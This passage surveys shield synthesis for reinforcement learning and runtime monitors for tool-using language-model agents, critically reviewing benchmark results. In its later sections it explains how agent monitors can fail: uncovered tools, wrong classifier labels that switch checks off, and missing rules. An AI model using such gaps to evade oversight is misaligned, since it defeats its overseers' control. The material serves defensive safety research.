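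SemML also avoids building the whole automaton. It alternates between adding states and checking whether the part built so far is enough to determine the winner of the game, using a machine-learning model to choose which moves to explore first. A bad choice slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong. A small part of the game is often enough for a controller, but a shield built from the same part would have to forbid every output that leads outside it, including safe ones.

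Compositional methods take advantage of specifications that are conjunctions of rules. If the system cannot avoid breaking a rule from some state of that rule's automaton, every combination containing that state is also lost, so a solver can discard the state before forming the product. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) tests this general approach with a tool called Cosy. Of 3,380 LTLf specifications, Cosy solved 3,149, the next best tool, Nike, solved 3,000, and the weakest, Lisa, solved 2,169. Cosy solved 94% of the 1,689 conjunctions (1,590) and 92% of the other formulas, which it could not divide, so conjunctions were no harder for it. The method cannot divide a specification that is one large formula, and it may eliminate few combinations early when rules interact closely.

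### Monitors inside the specification

A monitor can also handle part of the synthesis problem. In the specification language Spectra, engineers can define a monitor as a variable with an initial value and update rules, then use that variable in the specification. The extra bit for the response rule is such a monitor. The solver still has to include the monitor's states in the game.

*Incorporating Monitors in Reactive Synthesis without Paying the Price* (Azzopardi, Piterman and Schneider, 2021) removes monitors from the synthesis game. In its specification language, D:φ means that the LTL formula φ must hold from the moment the monitor D raises its flag. In one example, D counts knocks at a door, and after the n-th knock the controller must open the door, greet the visitor and close the door again. The synthesis tool builds a controller only for these three actions, and the finished program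 runs the monitor until it raises its flag, then runs the controller. The value of n therefore does not affect the synthesis problem, whereas in plain LTL the automaton would need at least n states to count the knocks.

The monitor may use variables with infinitely many values, for example to compute the average frequency of an event. Earlier languages used regular expressions as triggers. Synthesis for these languages is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the algorithms must include every state of the trigger.

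The method limits what the monitor and the controller can share. The monitor observes only inputs, so a trigger cannot depend on what the system has done, and the formula places no requirement on the outputs before the flag. If the monitor and the controller are to take turns forever, φ must be a co-safety formula, because otherwise the controller may never finish. The method focuses on assumptions about single steps, such as G (a → X b), and about recurrence, such as G F a. If such an assumption holds for a whole run, it also holds from any later point, so a controller that starts late can still rely on it. An assumption such as F a would not work, because a might occur only before the flag.

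### Are the worst cases rare?

The family with n-bit blocks is artificial, and the small monitors for single rules from practice suggest that engineers seldom write anything like it. It is therefore plausible that the second exponential blowup rarely occurs for a single rule.

Even when every rule is simple, synthesis can fail because the conjunction is too large. Twenty unrelated rules with two states each have a product with about a million states. The process-mining formulas on which automata construction timed out were also conjunctions of simple rules.

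The competition results cannot show how often synthesis would fail in real projects, because the organisers' aim is to compare tools. A family of specifications with ten sizes will include some that are too large for any tool, so the 128 unsolved specifications show only the limits of current tools. The 924 easy ones are no better as an estimate, since they include the small members of the same families.

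The risk is manageable for a monitor, because an engineer with 40 safety rules can run 40 small monitors or use progression on the whole conjunction. For a shield, 40 small shields are enough if each rule concerns its own outputs, but if all the rules constrain the same few outputs, the shield needs the full product. In that case, there is no reliable way to predict from the rules alone whether a tool will finish.

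## What does a shield guarantee for a learned controller?

Because synthesis treats the controller as a black box, a shield can also protect a system controlled by a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to verify directly.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward. To find one, the agent has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. It can learn to avoid crashes from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed.

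### Connecting the shield to the learner

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a shield during and after training. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

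The shield needs only a coarse model of the tank. In this model, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. Combining the model's 100 water levels with the six states of the automaton for the rules gives a safety game with 602 states, including one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that contradicts the model.

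Once the valve opens, the tank can gain six litres before the valve may close again. The automaton treats any level above 99 litres as unsafe, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could then lose three litres and the lowest safe level is 1 litre.

A pre-shield, which offers the agent only safe actions, is simple to add if the learning algorithm can work with a restricted set of actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield, which replaces the agent's unsafe choices, is generally easier to add, but the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a rejected action.

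Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The agent should credit the reward that follows to keeping the valve closed, because that was the action taken. Alshiekh and colleagues describe giving the rejected action either a penalty or the same reward as the replacement. The agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

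### What the guarantee depends on

The correctness proof covers every run that the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together. Each run satisfies the specification for as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it applies to the first minute of training as much as to the finished controller. It does assume that the specification, the model and the mapping from sensor data to propositions are right, and the tank shows what happens if one of them is wrong:

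| Assumption | Example of a failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every danger | Nobody wrote a rule about temperature | The shield lets the water boil |
| The model includes everything the environment can do | The inflow reaches 3 litres per second | The valve opens at 93 litres and the level can rise to 102 |
| The sensor data give the right propositions | The sensor reads 2 litres too low | The valve opens at a true level of 95 and the level can rise to 101 |

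The last assumption is especially doubtful for systems that rely on cameras. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The shield in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction stops protecting when the environment contradicts the model. The game counts this as a win for the system, so the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense for synthesis, because no strategy can prepare for arbitrary behaviour. In a real tank, however, one unexpected surge would switch off all the rules, including those the shield could still enforce. The shield can detect the contradiction, so an engineer can use that detection to trigger a fallback. When safety is no longer certain, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking or landing, or the safest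 action still available.

The model can include known errors. If the sensor may read up to 2 litres too low, the shield must forbid opening the valve when the reading is above 91. Delayed readings have a similar effect. While the valve is open, the level can rise by 2 litres per second, so the valve must close once the level exceeds 97. If readings arrive one second late, it must close once the reading exceeds 95.

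In both cases the shield may allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. Computing policies for such partially observed systems is hard and sometimes undecidable. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can still be safe if it permits only some of the safe actions, though it then interferes more with the controller.

### Does the agent still learn?

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that they also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This requires two conditions:

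- The shield must not change during training. If it replaces an action, it must choose the replacement with fixed probabilities, which may depend on the current state and the agent's ranking.
- The agent must have access to the shield's state. At 50 litres, for example, whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, which the water level doesn't show.

The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield allows. The argument doesn't cover algorithms that may fail to converge even without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that relax their limits as the agent improves, and the argument doesn't apply while those limits are still changing.

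Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields in small simulated environments:

| Environment | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with walls | under 2 seconds | Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving obstacle | under 2 seconds | Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
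| Car on a track, with a neural network as controller | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | under 1 second | Agents with and without a shield reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner |
| Maze with a pursuer, as in Pac-Man | under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

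This is early evidence that a shield can speed up learning as well as prevent accidents. The tests tell us less about how shields perform when their models are wrong, since the robots' shields used precise models of their grids. The second result also suggests that penalties for rejected actions can steer an agent away from the best path.

Könighofer and colleagues later trained a delivery drone, with and without a shield, in a grid where another drone tried to collide with it. The shielded agent had no collisions during training. Averaged over five training runs, the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it took much longer and had many collisions while learning.

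An agent can earn a good reward and still be unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test with a slippery cliff above lava, where the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents also fell in a few times, because their shields allowed a small risk.

### Outputs that are numbers

The water-tank agent only opens or closes a valve, but many controllers output numbers. An engineer can represent each numerical condition by a proposition, but a shield that uses only the propositions may choose an impossible combination of truth values. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which μ is the relative error of an engine's air-fuel ratio. One proposition stands for |μ| < 0.2 and the other for |μ| < 0.02. An ordinary shield could correct an output by making the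 second true while leaving the first false, which is impossible for any value of μ.

The method checks in advance which predicates are compatible and adds two automata to the safety game. One excludes corrections that no real number can satisfy. The other identifies inputs that can never occur, so the shield doesn't have to handle them.

During the run, the shield still has to turn the chosen combination into a number. Both −0.19 and 0 satisfy the rule |μ| < 0.2, for example, but a sudden jump in the value could disturb other components. The shield therefore predicts a value from recent ones and checks whether it satisfies the constraints. If it doesn't, a solver finds a permitted value close to the recent average.

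For 13 combinations of rules from seven applications, synthesis took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds, and each correction took less than half a millisecond. The prediction step was meant to save time, but in four of the 13 cases, responses that used it were slower on average than those that needed the solver.

In one simulation, the shield kept a car from entering an intersection after the researchers injected a faulty acceleration. In another, it kept μ within its limits, but only in the value that other components received. It did not change the mixture in the engine, so Wu and colleagues describe their goal as limiting the effects of a faulty output.

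*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows formulas to compare inputs and outputs directly and supports other kinds of data, such as integers and arrays. In its example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller chooses y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. Otherwise, the current y must not exceed x.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
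|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Controller's y | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Shield's y | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

At step 5, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and it must be at most 10 because x is now 10. The only possible correction is 10.

To build the shield, the method groups the infinitely many inputs according to which combinations of conditions the controller can still make true. This turns the specification into an ordinary LTL formula that is realizable exactly when the original is, and that existing tools can handle. The method works for every theory in which an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...".

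A shield that uses the winning region changes fewer outputs than one that follows a single synthesized controller. The second kind is faster to compute, but it rejects safe outputs that satisfy a different combination of conditions. Both kinds can search for a safe value close to the rejected one.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that their method takes an average of 0.157 milliseconds per output, compared with 0.557 for Wu and colleagues' method on the same 13 specifications. The comparison is doubtful because 0.557 matches the sum of two response times that Wu and colleagues published, one for successful predictions and one for failed ones. A prediction either succeeds or fails, so adding the two overstates the time. Failed predictions alone average about 0.29 milliseconds. The two groups may also have used different computers.

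### Are shields too cautious?

A shield has to guard against everything its model allows. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second in practice, opening the valve would be safe at up to 94.5 litres, but a shield built for 2 litres per second would still forbid it above 93 litres. A more precise model would solve this problem, but it would not help a drone in wind that could occasionally push it into a wall, because a shield with an absolute guarantee forbids any action that might lead to a collision, however unlikely.

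Probabilistic shields accept some risk. The best-known kind, which Jansen and colleagues introduced, compares an action with the safest one available. In the version that Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define, the shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where the risk is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent chooses as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, but if the safest has a risk of 40%, the limit is 80%. If some action has no risk at all, the shield forbids every action that has any.

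Könighofer and colleagues instead use a fixed limit on the risk within a certain number of steps. They use a four-step corridor to show how an agent can exceed this limit despite the shield. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10% chance of failure. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent may use B only once. But the shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will act safely afterwards, so it allows B every time. An agent that always chooses B fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

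Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some acceptable policy. Suppose a robot moves left or right with equal probability, and on each side one action is safe while another certainly causes a crash. If the limit is 50%, a policy that crashes only on the left is acceptable, and so is one that crashes only on the right. A shield that interferes with neither must also allow a policy that crashes on both sides, and therefore always crashes, because each run of that policy could also be a run of one of the acceptable policies.

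A violation budget avoids this problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a total allowed probability of violation, which it must divide among the possible next states before it acts. The expected budget after each step must not exceed the current one, and a violation uses up a budget of 1.

In the corridor, the agent starts with 0.1. If it chooses B, it needs a budget of 1 for the 10% chance of failure, so nothing remains for the other 90%:

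0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

It can therefore use B only once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly the safe policies. This result is consistent with Heck and colleagues' theorem because the agent supplies extra information. The robot would have to assign its whole budget to the left or the right before chance decides, and the shield would then block the crash on the other side.

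In the drone experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, agents allowed a small collision risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the shield limited the collision risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With a 0% limit, the agent learned a long detour around a building. With a 3% or 5% limit, it learned a path between the buildings that kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent's path.

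A post-shield can also lose reward by choosing a poor replacement for an unsafe action. The shield in Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux's *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates the safe alternatives a few steps ahead and chooses between them by expected reward. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

### What if there is no model?

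Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of shielding, but an unavoidable one. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, a shield needs some information about how. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination or the outside temperature. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, but note that real applications may need far larger models.

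An engineer can also estimate a model from data. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a probabilistic shield with a strict guarantee when the safety dynamics are known. Using estimated probabilities in such a shield can break the guarantee. Suppose an action is allowed to fail at most 2% of the time but actually fails 3% of the time. In 100 trials, it has about a 19% chance of failing at most once, and the estimate would then make it look safe.

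Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each estimated probability with a set of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence, and their shield plans for the worst value in the set. With more samples, the sets shrink and the shield allows more actions. In their experiments, these shields kept the agents safe, while agents whose shields used single estimates could violate the safety limit.

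The result contains two probabilities. For example, an engineer might be 99% confident that the model is right and, if it is, the risk of a violation is at most 5%. The confidence applies only to the environment that produced the samples. If they came from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator. The old samples also stop supporting the guarantee if the real environment changes later.

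*ProSh* (2025) uses a "backup critic", a learned estimate of the risk under a safe policy, instead of a transition model. Its guarantee depends on how accurate this estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Checking the estimate's accuracy may be even harder than checking that a transition model is correct.

Robots are harder to shield because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot's safety rules must therefore refer to continuous states and actions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to find a region and actions that keep the next state inside it with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This guarantee covers a single step, so with ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of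 staying inside for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) limits the sum of the risks over all steps. If the permitted risks at successive steps are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the total stays below 1% however long the system runs. The shield allows an action only if a backup controller could very probably return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. Running the shield at every step takes up most of the training time.

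### Can the shield come off after training?

An agent can become dependent on its shield. If a rejected action earns the same reward as its replacement, the agent has no reason to avoid it. At 95 litres, choosing "open" earns the same reward as choosing "close", because the valve stays closed either way. Without the shield, the same policy could flood the tank. Penalties for rejected actions discourage them but, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, do not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries a forbidden action and so learns nothing about its consequences.

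Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on permanently. The guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together, so only this option preserves it. Gradually switching the shield off during training may teach the agent to imitate it, but the resulting policy has no proof of safety. They did not test trained agents without their shields, so their experiments don't show how much the agents depend on them.

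A liveness guarantee can also weaken when training ends, even if the shield stays on. Könighofer and colleagues explain that keeping a drone's destination reachable can be enough to get it there if the agent sometimes acts at random, since it will then eventually take the necessary steps. Designers often turn off random actions after training, and the drone may then circle safely forever without reaching its destination.

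A permanent shield must work for as long as the controller does. If the shield's sensor fails, control passes to the learned policy, which has the least training in the states where the shield used to intervene. The fallback should therefore be a separate, simple controller, such as one that lands a drone.

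## Can such monitors supervise language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search a mailbox, look up an order or pay a refund. A monitor can treat it as a black box, as a shield treats a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But nobody has a transition model of a customer or a mailbox, so there is usually no safety game to solve. This doesn't matter for many rules, because an agent can refrain from making a call, whereas a traffic light must show something at every step. If the rules only forbid calls, doing nothing is always safe, so a monitor can enforce them by blocking each call that would complete a bad prefix.

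### A refund rule as a formula

The trace consists of the agent's tool calls with their arguments, the results, and the messages between the agent and the user. It leaves out the model's reasoning, which affects the outside world only through calls and messages. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace. A tool's result is added to the record of its call when it arrives, so the "next" operator X refers to the agent's next action.

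Suppose a shop's agent must not pay a refund before it has verified the customer's identity. The formula has the same form as the weaker thread rule:

¬refund W verified.

Here *verified* has to mean that the identity check succeeded, not just that the agent called it. A monitor that uses progression stores the formula that remains:

| Step | Proposed call | Decision | Result | Formula stored afterwards |
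|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up the return policy | allow | policy text | ¬refund W verified |
| 2 | check identity | allow | no match | ¬refund W verified |
| 3 | refund | block | none | ¬refund W verified |
| 4 | check identity | allow | match | *true* |
| 5 | refund | allow | paid | *true* |

The blocked call at step 3 must not enter this trace. If it did, the stored formula would become *false* and the monitor would block every later call, even though the shop had paid nothing. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore distinguishes attempts from completed effects. A separate audit monitor can still record the attempt.

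A monitor for this formula needs only one bit of memory. If a conversation can involve several customers, the rule becomes G ∀c. (refund(c) → once verified(c)), and the monitor needs a table of verified customers, as in first-order monitoring.

### Checking calls while the model writes them

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, has its own small rule language. Its main operators state that one call must come before or after another, and conditions can refer to arguments, earlier results and the current contents of a database. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic with explicit time points. The refund rule becomes

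∀t. (refund(t) → ∃t′. (t′ < t ∧ verified(t′))).

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether some finite continuation satisfies all the rules. It releases the call only if Z3 finds such a continuation. It therefore blocks any call for which Z3 times out, even one the rules permit.

With open-weight models, Agent-C also controls how the model writes the call. It checks the type of each argument as soon as the model writes it, and the rules once the call is complete. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the tool's name and lets the model choose again. Commercial providers don't allow this control, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message instead of a call.

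Agent-C cannot make the model perform a required action. For example, if every opened file must later be closed and the model stops before closing one, the run ends with an error status. The correctness theorem for complete runs covers only those that end without this status.

### What does 100% conformance mean?

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and for each setting they added 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Every agent with Agent-C followed the policy in all of the tasks. The table shows results for the ordinary retail tasks. AgentSpec is another rule language for agents, and DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an agent follows a written policy.

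| Model | Safeguard | Conformed to policy | Conformed and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

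The 100% score is expected, because a monitor that blocks every call that breaks its rules must score 100% on any measure based on the same rules. The score is good evidence that the implementation works, but little evidence that the rules express everything in the policy document.

The harm scores are a more independent test, because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each adversarial task by hand. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in five of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. But even if the 17 tasks were a random sample, zero completions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

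The comparison with other safeguards is also limited. Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec and DynaGuard only with the three open-weight Qwen3 models. They left both out of the Claude and GPT-5 tests because neither safeguard can guarantee conformance, which is not a good reason to leave their performance unmeasured. AgentSpec also had no harmful outcomes in four of its six adversarial tests, and with Qwen3-32B it completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

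The completion figures are the more useful result for someone choosing a safeguard, because they show that blocking calls need not make an agent complete fewer tasks. Conformance alone doesn't make an agent competent, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C completed only 43.5% of the airline tasks.

### Contracts and the rules nobody wrote

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent uses contracts made of two LTLf formulas. The assumption specifies what the environment must provide, such as valid authorization data, and the guarantee specifies what the agent must do in return. If the assumption fails permanently, the report attributes the failure to the environment rather than the agent. Counters outside the formulas track quantities such as the number of transfers, so the monitor treats "at most two transfers" as an ordinary proposition.

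The implementation progresses each formula instead of building its automaton, so it can report a violation late. It monitors each contract separately and checks for conflicts between them before deployment by testing whether all the assumptions and guarantees can hold together.

In a live test, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks in each:

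| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, and no rules in the prompt | 91% | 32% | none |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the agent that had the rules in its prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, because a monitor only blocks bad calls and doesn't help the agent choose good ones.

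The contracts did less well in a second test, in which Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs of 23 models. The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the other four. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test, they caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The 98% from the live test is therefore a poor estimate of the share of violations the contracts can recognise.

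The researchers then set the most influential proposition, whether the main action had succeeded, to its true value in every run. The share of unsafe runs caught rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that no contract covered.

Contracts can also reveal violations that a benchmark's own score misses. On τ²-bench, which scores only the final state of the database, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When success also required obeying 37 rules from the policy documents, the figure was 0% in every domain. Most of this drop came from one strict but fairly harmless rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%.

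Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Combining monitors

Temporal formulas work well for tracking approvals but are awkward for inspecting the text of a report. Ferrando's AgenticRV system lets different kinds of monitor check the same call and blocks the call if a required monitor rejects it. In his example, an agent repairs computer systems after an incident. A temporal monitor requires an approval within the last six steps and a backup within the last three before any repair. A short program checks each report's destination and searches its text for a secret key.

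Ferrando tested the combination on seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through. Together they blocked all six, and no configuration blocked a safe call. The scripted tests used no language model, and the four additional runs that did were single demonstrations. The experiment shows that the monitors can work together, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in practice.

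Ferrando also proves that a monitor has enough information to give exact answers only if any two histories that give it the same input require the same answer. In one example, an approval for incident A must not permit a report about incident B. When he removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, the monitor released one report based on another incident's approval. When he hid the approvals instead, it blocked both legitimate reports in the test.

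Blocking prevents every unsafe effect only if every call with an effect passes through a checkpoint that decides calls one at a time and blocks the call if a monitor fails. The guarantee does not cover a tool that the agent can reach without going through the checkpoint.

### Recorded runs often lack the necessary history

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, to agent runs that others had recorded. Its five general rules each require an approval before one type of risky action: deletion, disabling a protection, payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

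| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule was broken |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, chains of calls that end in a harmful one | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

False alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs are too many for automatic blocking. They occur because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and never gets another turn, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. A list of suspicious tool names would give the same verdicts. The temporal logic did not cause the false alarms, since two other monitoring engines, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC runs.

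Rules are more precise when they use the history available in the runs. One rule for the banking tasks flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%. Kekatos and colleagues also found that false entries in the history can mislead such a rule. In their tests, trusting only the results of the agent's own lookups removed this weakness.

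None of the three attack benchmarks examined includes timestamps, so deadlines could not be tested on the recorded runs. Approvals are easier to find in τ-bench, whose policy tells the agent to ask for confirmation. There, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would catch.

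### Who decides whether a proposition is true?

A monitor can evaluate some propositions directly from a tool call, such as whether the tool is *refund* or whether the amount is at most $42. Propositions such as "the message reveals private data" are harder to evaluate. A text pattern can find a card number but not a customer's illness described in everyday words, so the monitor often needs another learned model to classify the message.

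As with a shield's sensor data, the correctness proof assumes these labels are correct, so if the classifier misses a leak, the monitor lets the private data out. The damage from a wrong label depends on the formula. Under G ¬leak, one missed leak releases one message, but under the refund rule, one false *verified* permits every later refund, because the stored formula becomes *true* and the monitor stops checking. False alarms are more likely in longer conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the monitor will interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-message conversations.

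Even simple labels can be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to risk types by searching for keywords in their names. At first, their program treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled unrelated Slack tools because "Slack" contains those letters. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. On 54 tool names labelled by hand, 90% of the corrected program's labels were right, and it found 84% of the labels it should have assigned. Other reasonable ways of labelling the tools gave detection rates between 69% and 80%, with false alarms in 26% to 44% of harmless runs.

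These figures measure keyword matching, which is simpler than judging the meaning of a message. R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, gives some idea of the harder problem. The five general rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, because the harm is usually in what the agent writes. ContrAgent's contracts, which can also match patterns in messages, flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. But Xiao and colleagues derived these contracts from R-Judge's list of risks, so the result may not hold for other data.

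A second check can catch some wrong labels. In one of Ferrando's scripts, a report containing a secret was labeled "no secret". The temporal monitor, which received only the label, would have released the report, but the program that read the text blocked it. This works only if the two checks don't make the same mistake.

Another precaution is to record how certain a verdict is. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each policy into rules about place, time and the meaning of text, then combines the results using four verdicts. An uncertain result from a text classifier can lead to a presumed violation but not a definite one. In the paper's simulations, the combination stopped all attacks with no observed false alarms when the system also blocked calls as a precaution. Someone still has to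 decide whether a presumed violation should stop the agent.

### From policy documents to formulas

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and a small difference in a formula can change the rule. With U instead of W, the refund rule would forbid a conversation that only concerns opening hours, just as the stronger thread rule forbids a hung start-up. Combining rules can also have unintended effects. Suppose the agent must verify the customer, then check the refund policy, then pay. Kamath and colleagues note that writing each step of such a sequence as "this call must come before that one" is stricter than intended. Here, it would stop the agent from checking the refund policy for an unverified customer who only has a question.

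The correctness proof covers only the formula, so a monitor can achieve 100% conformance while the agent breaks the company's policy.

In ContrAgent, a language model drafts each contract as a formula with placeholders, and a fixed procedure replaces the placeholders with propositions from a list. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. People reviewed every contract in the experiments, so the results do not measure how often the model's drafts were wrong. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

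Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into formulas, then ran Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks under the resulting rules. Conformance was 100% and the agent completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules, although the generated rules included some unnecessary checks. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy and one agent, and no customers tried to get around the rules. Both figures would also have been the same if the translation had left out a rule that the agent never came close to breaking in those 115 tasks.
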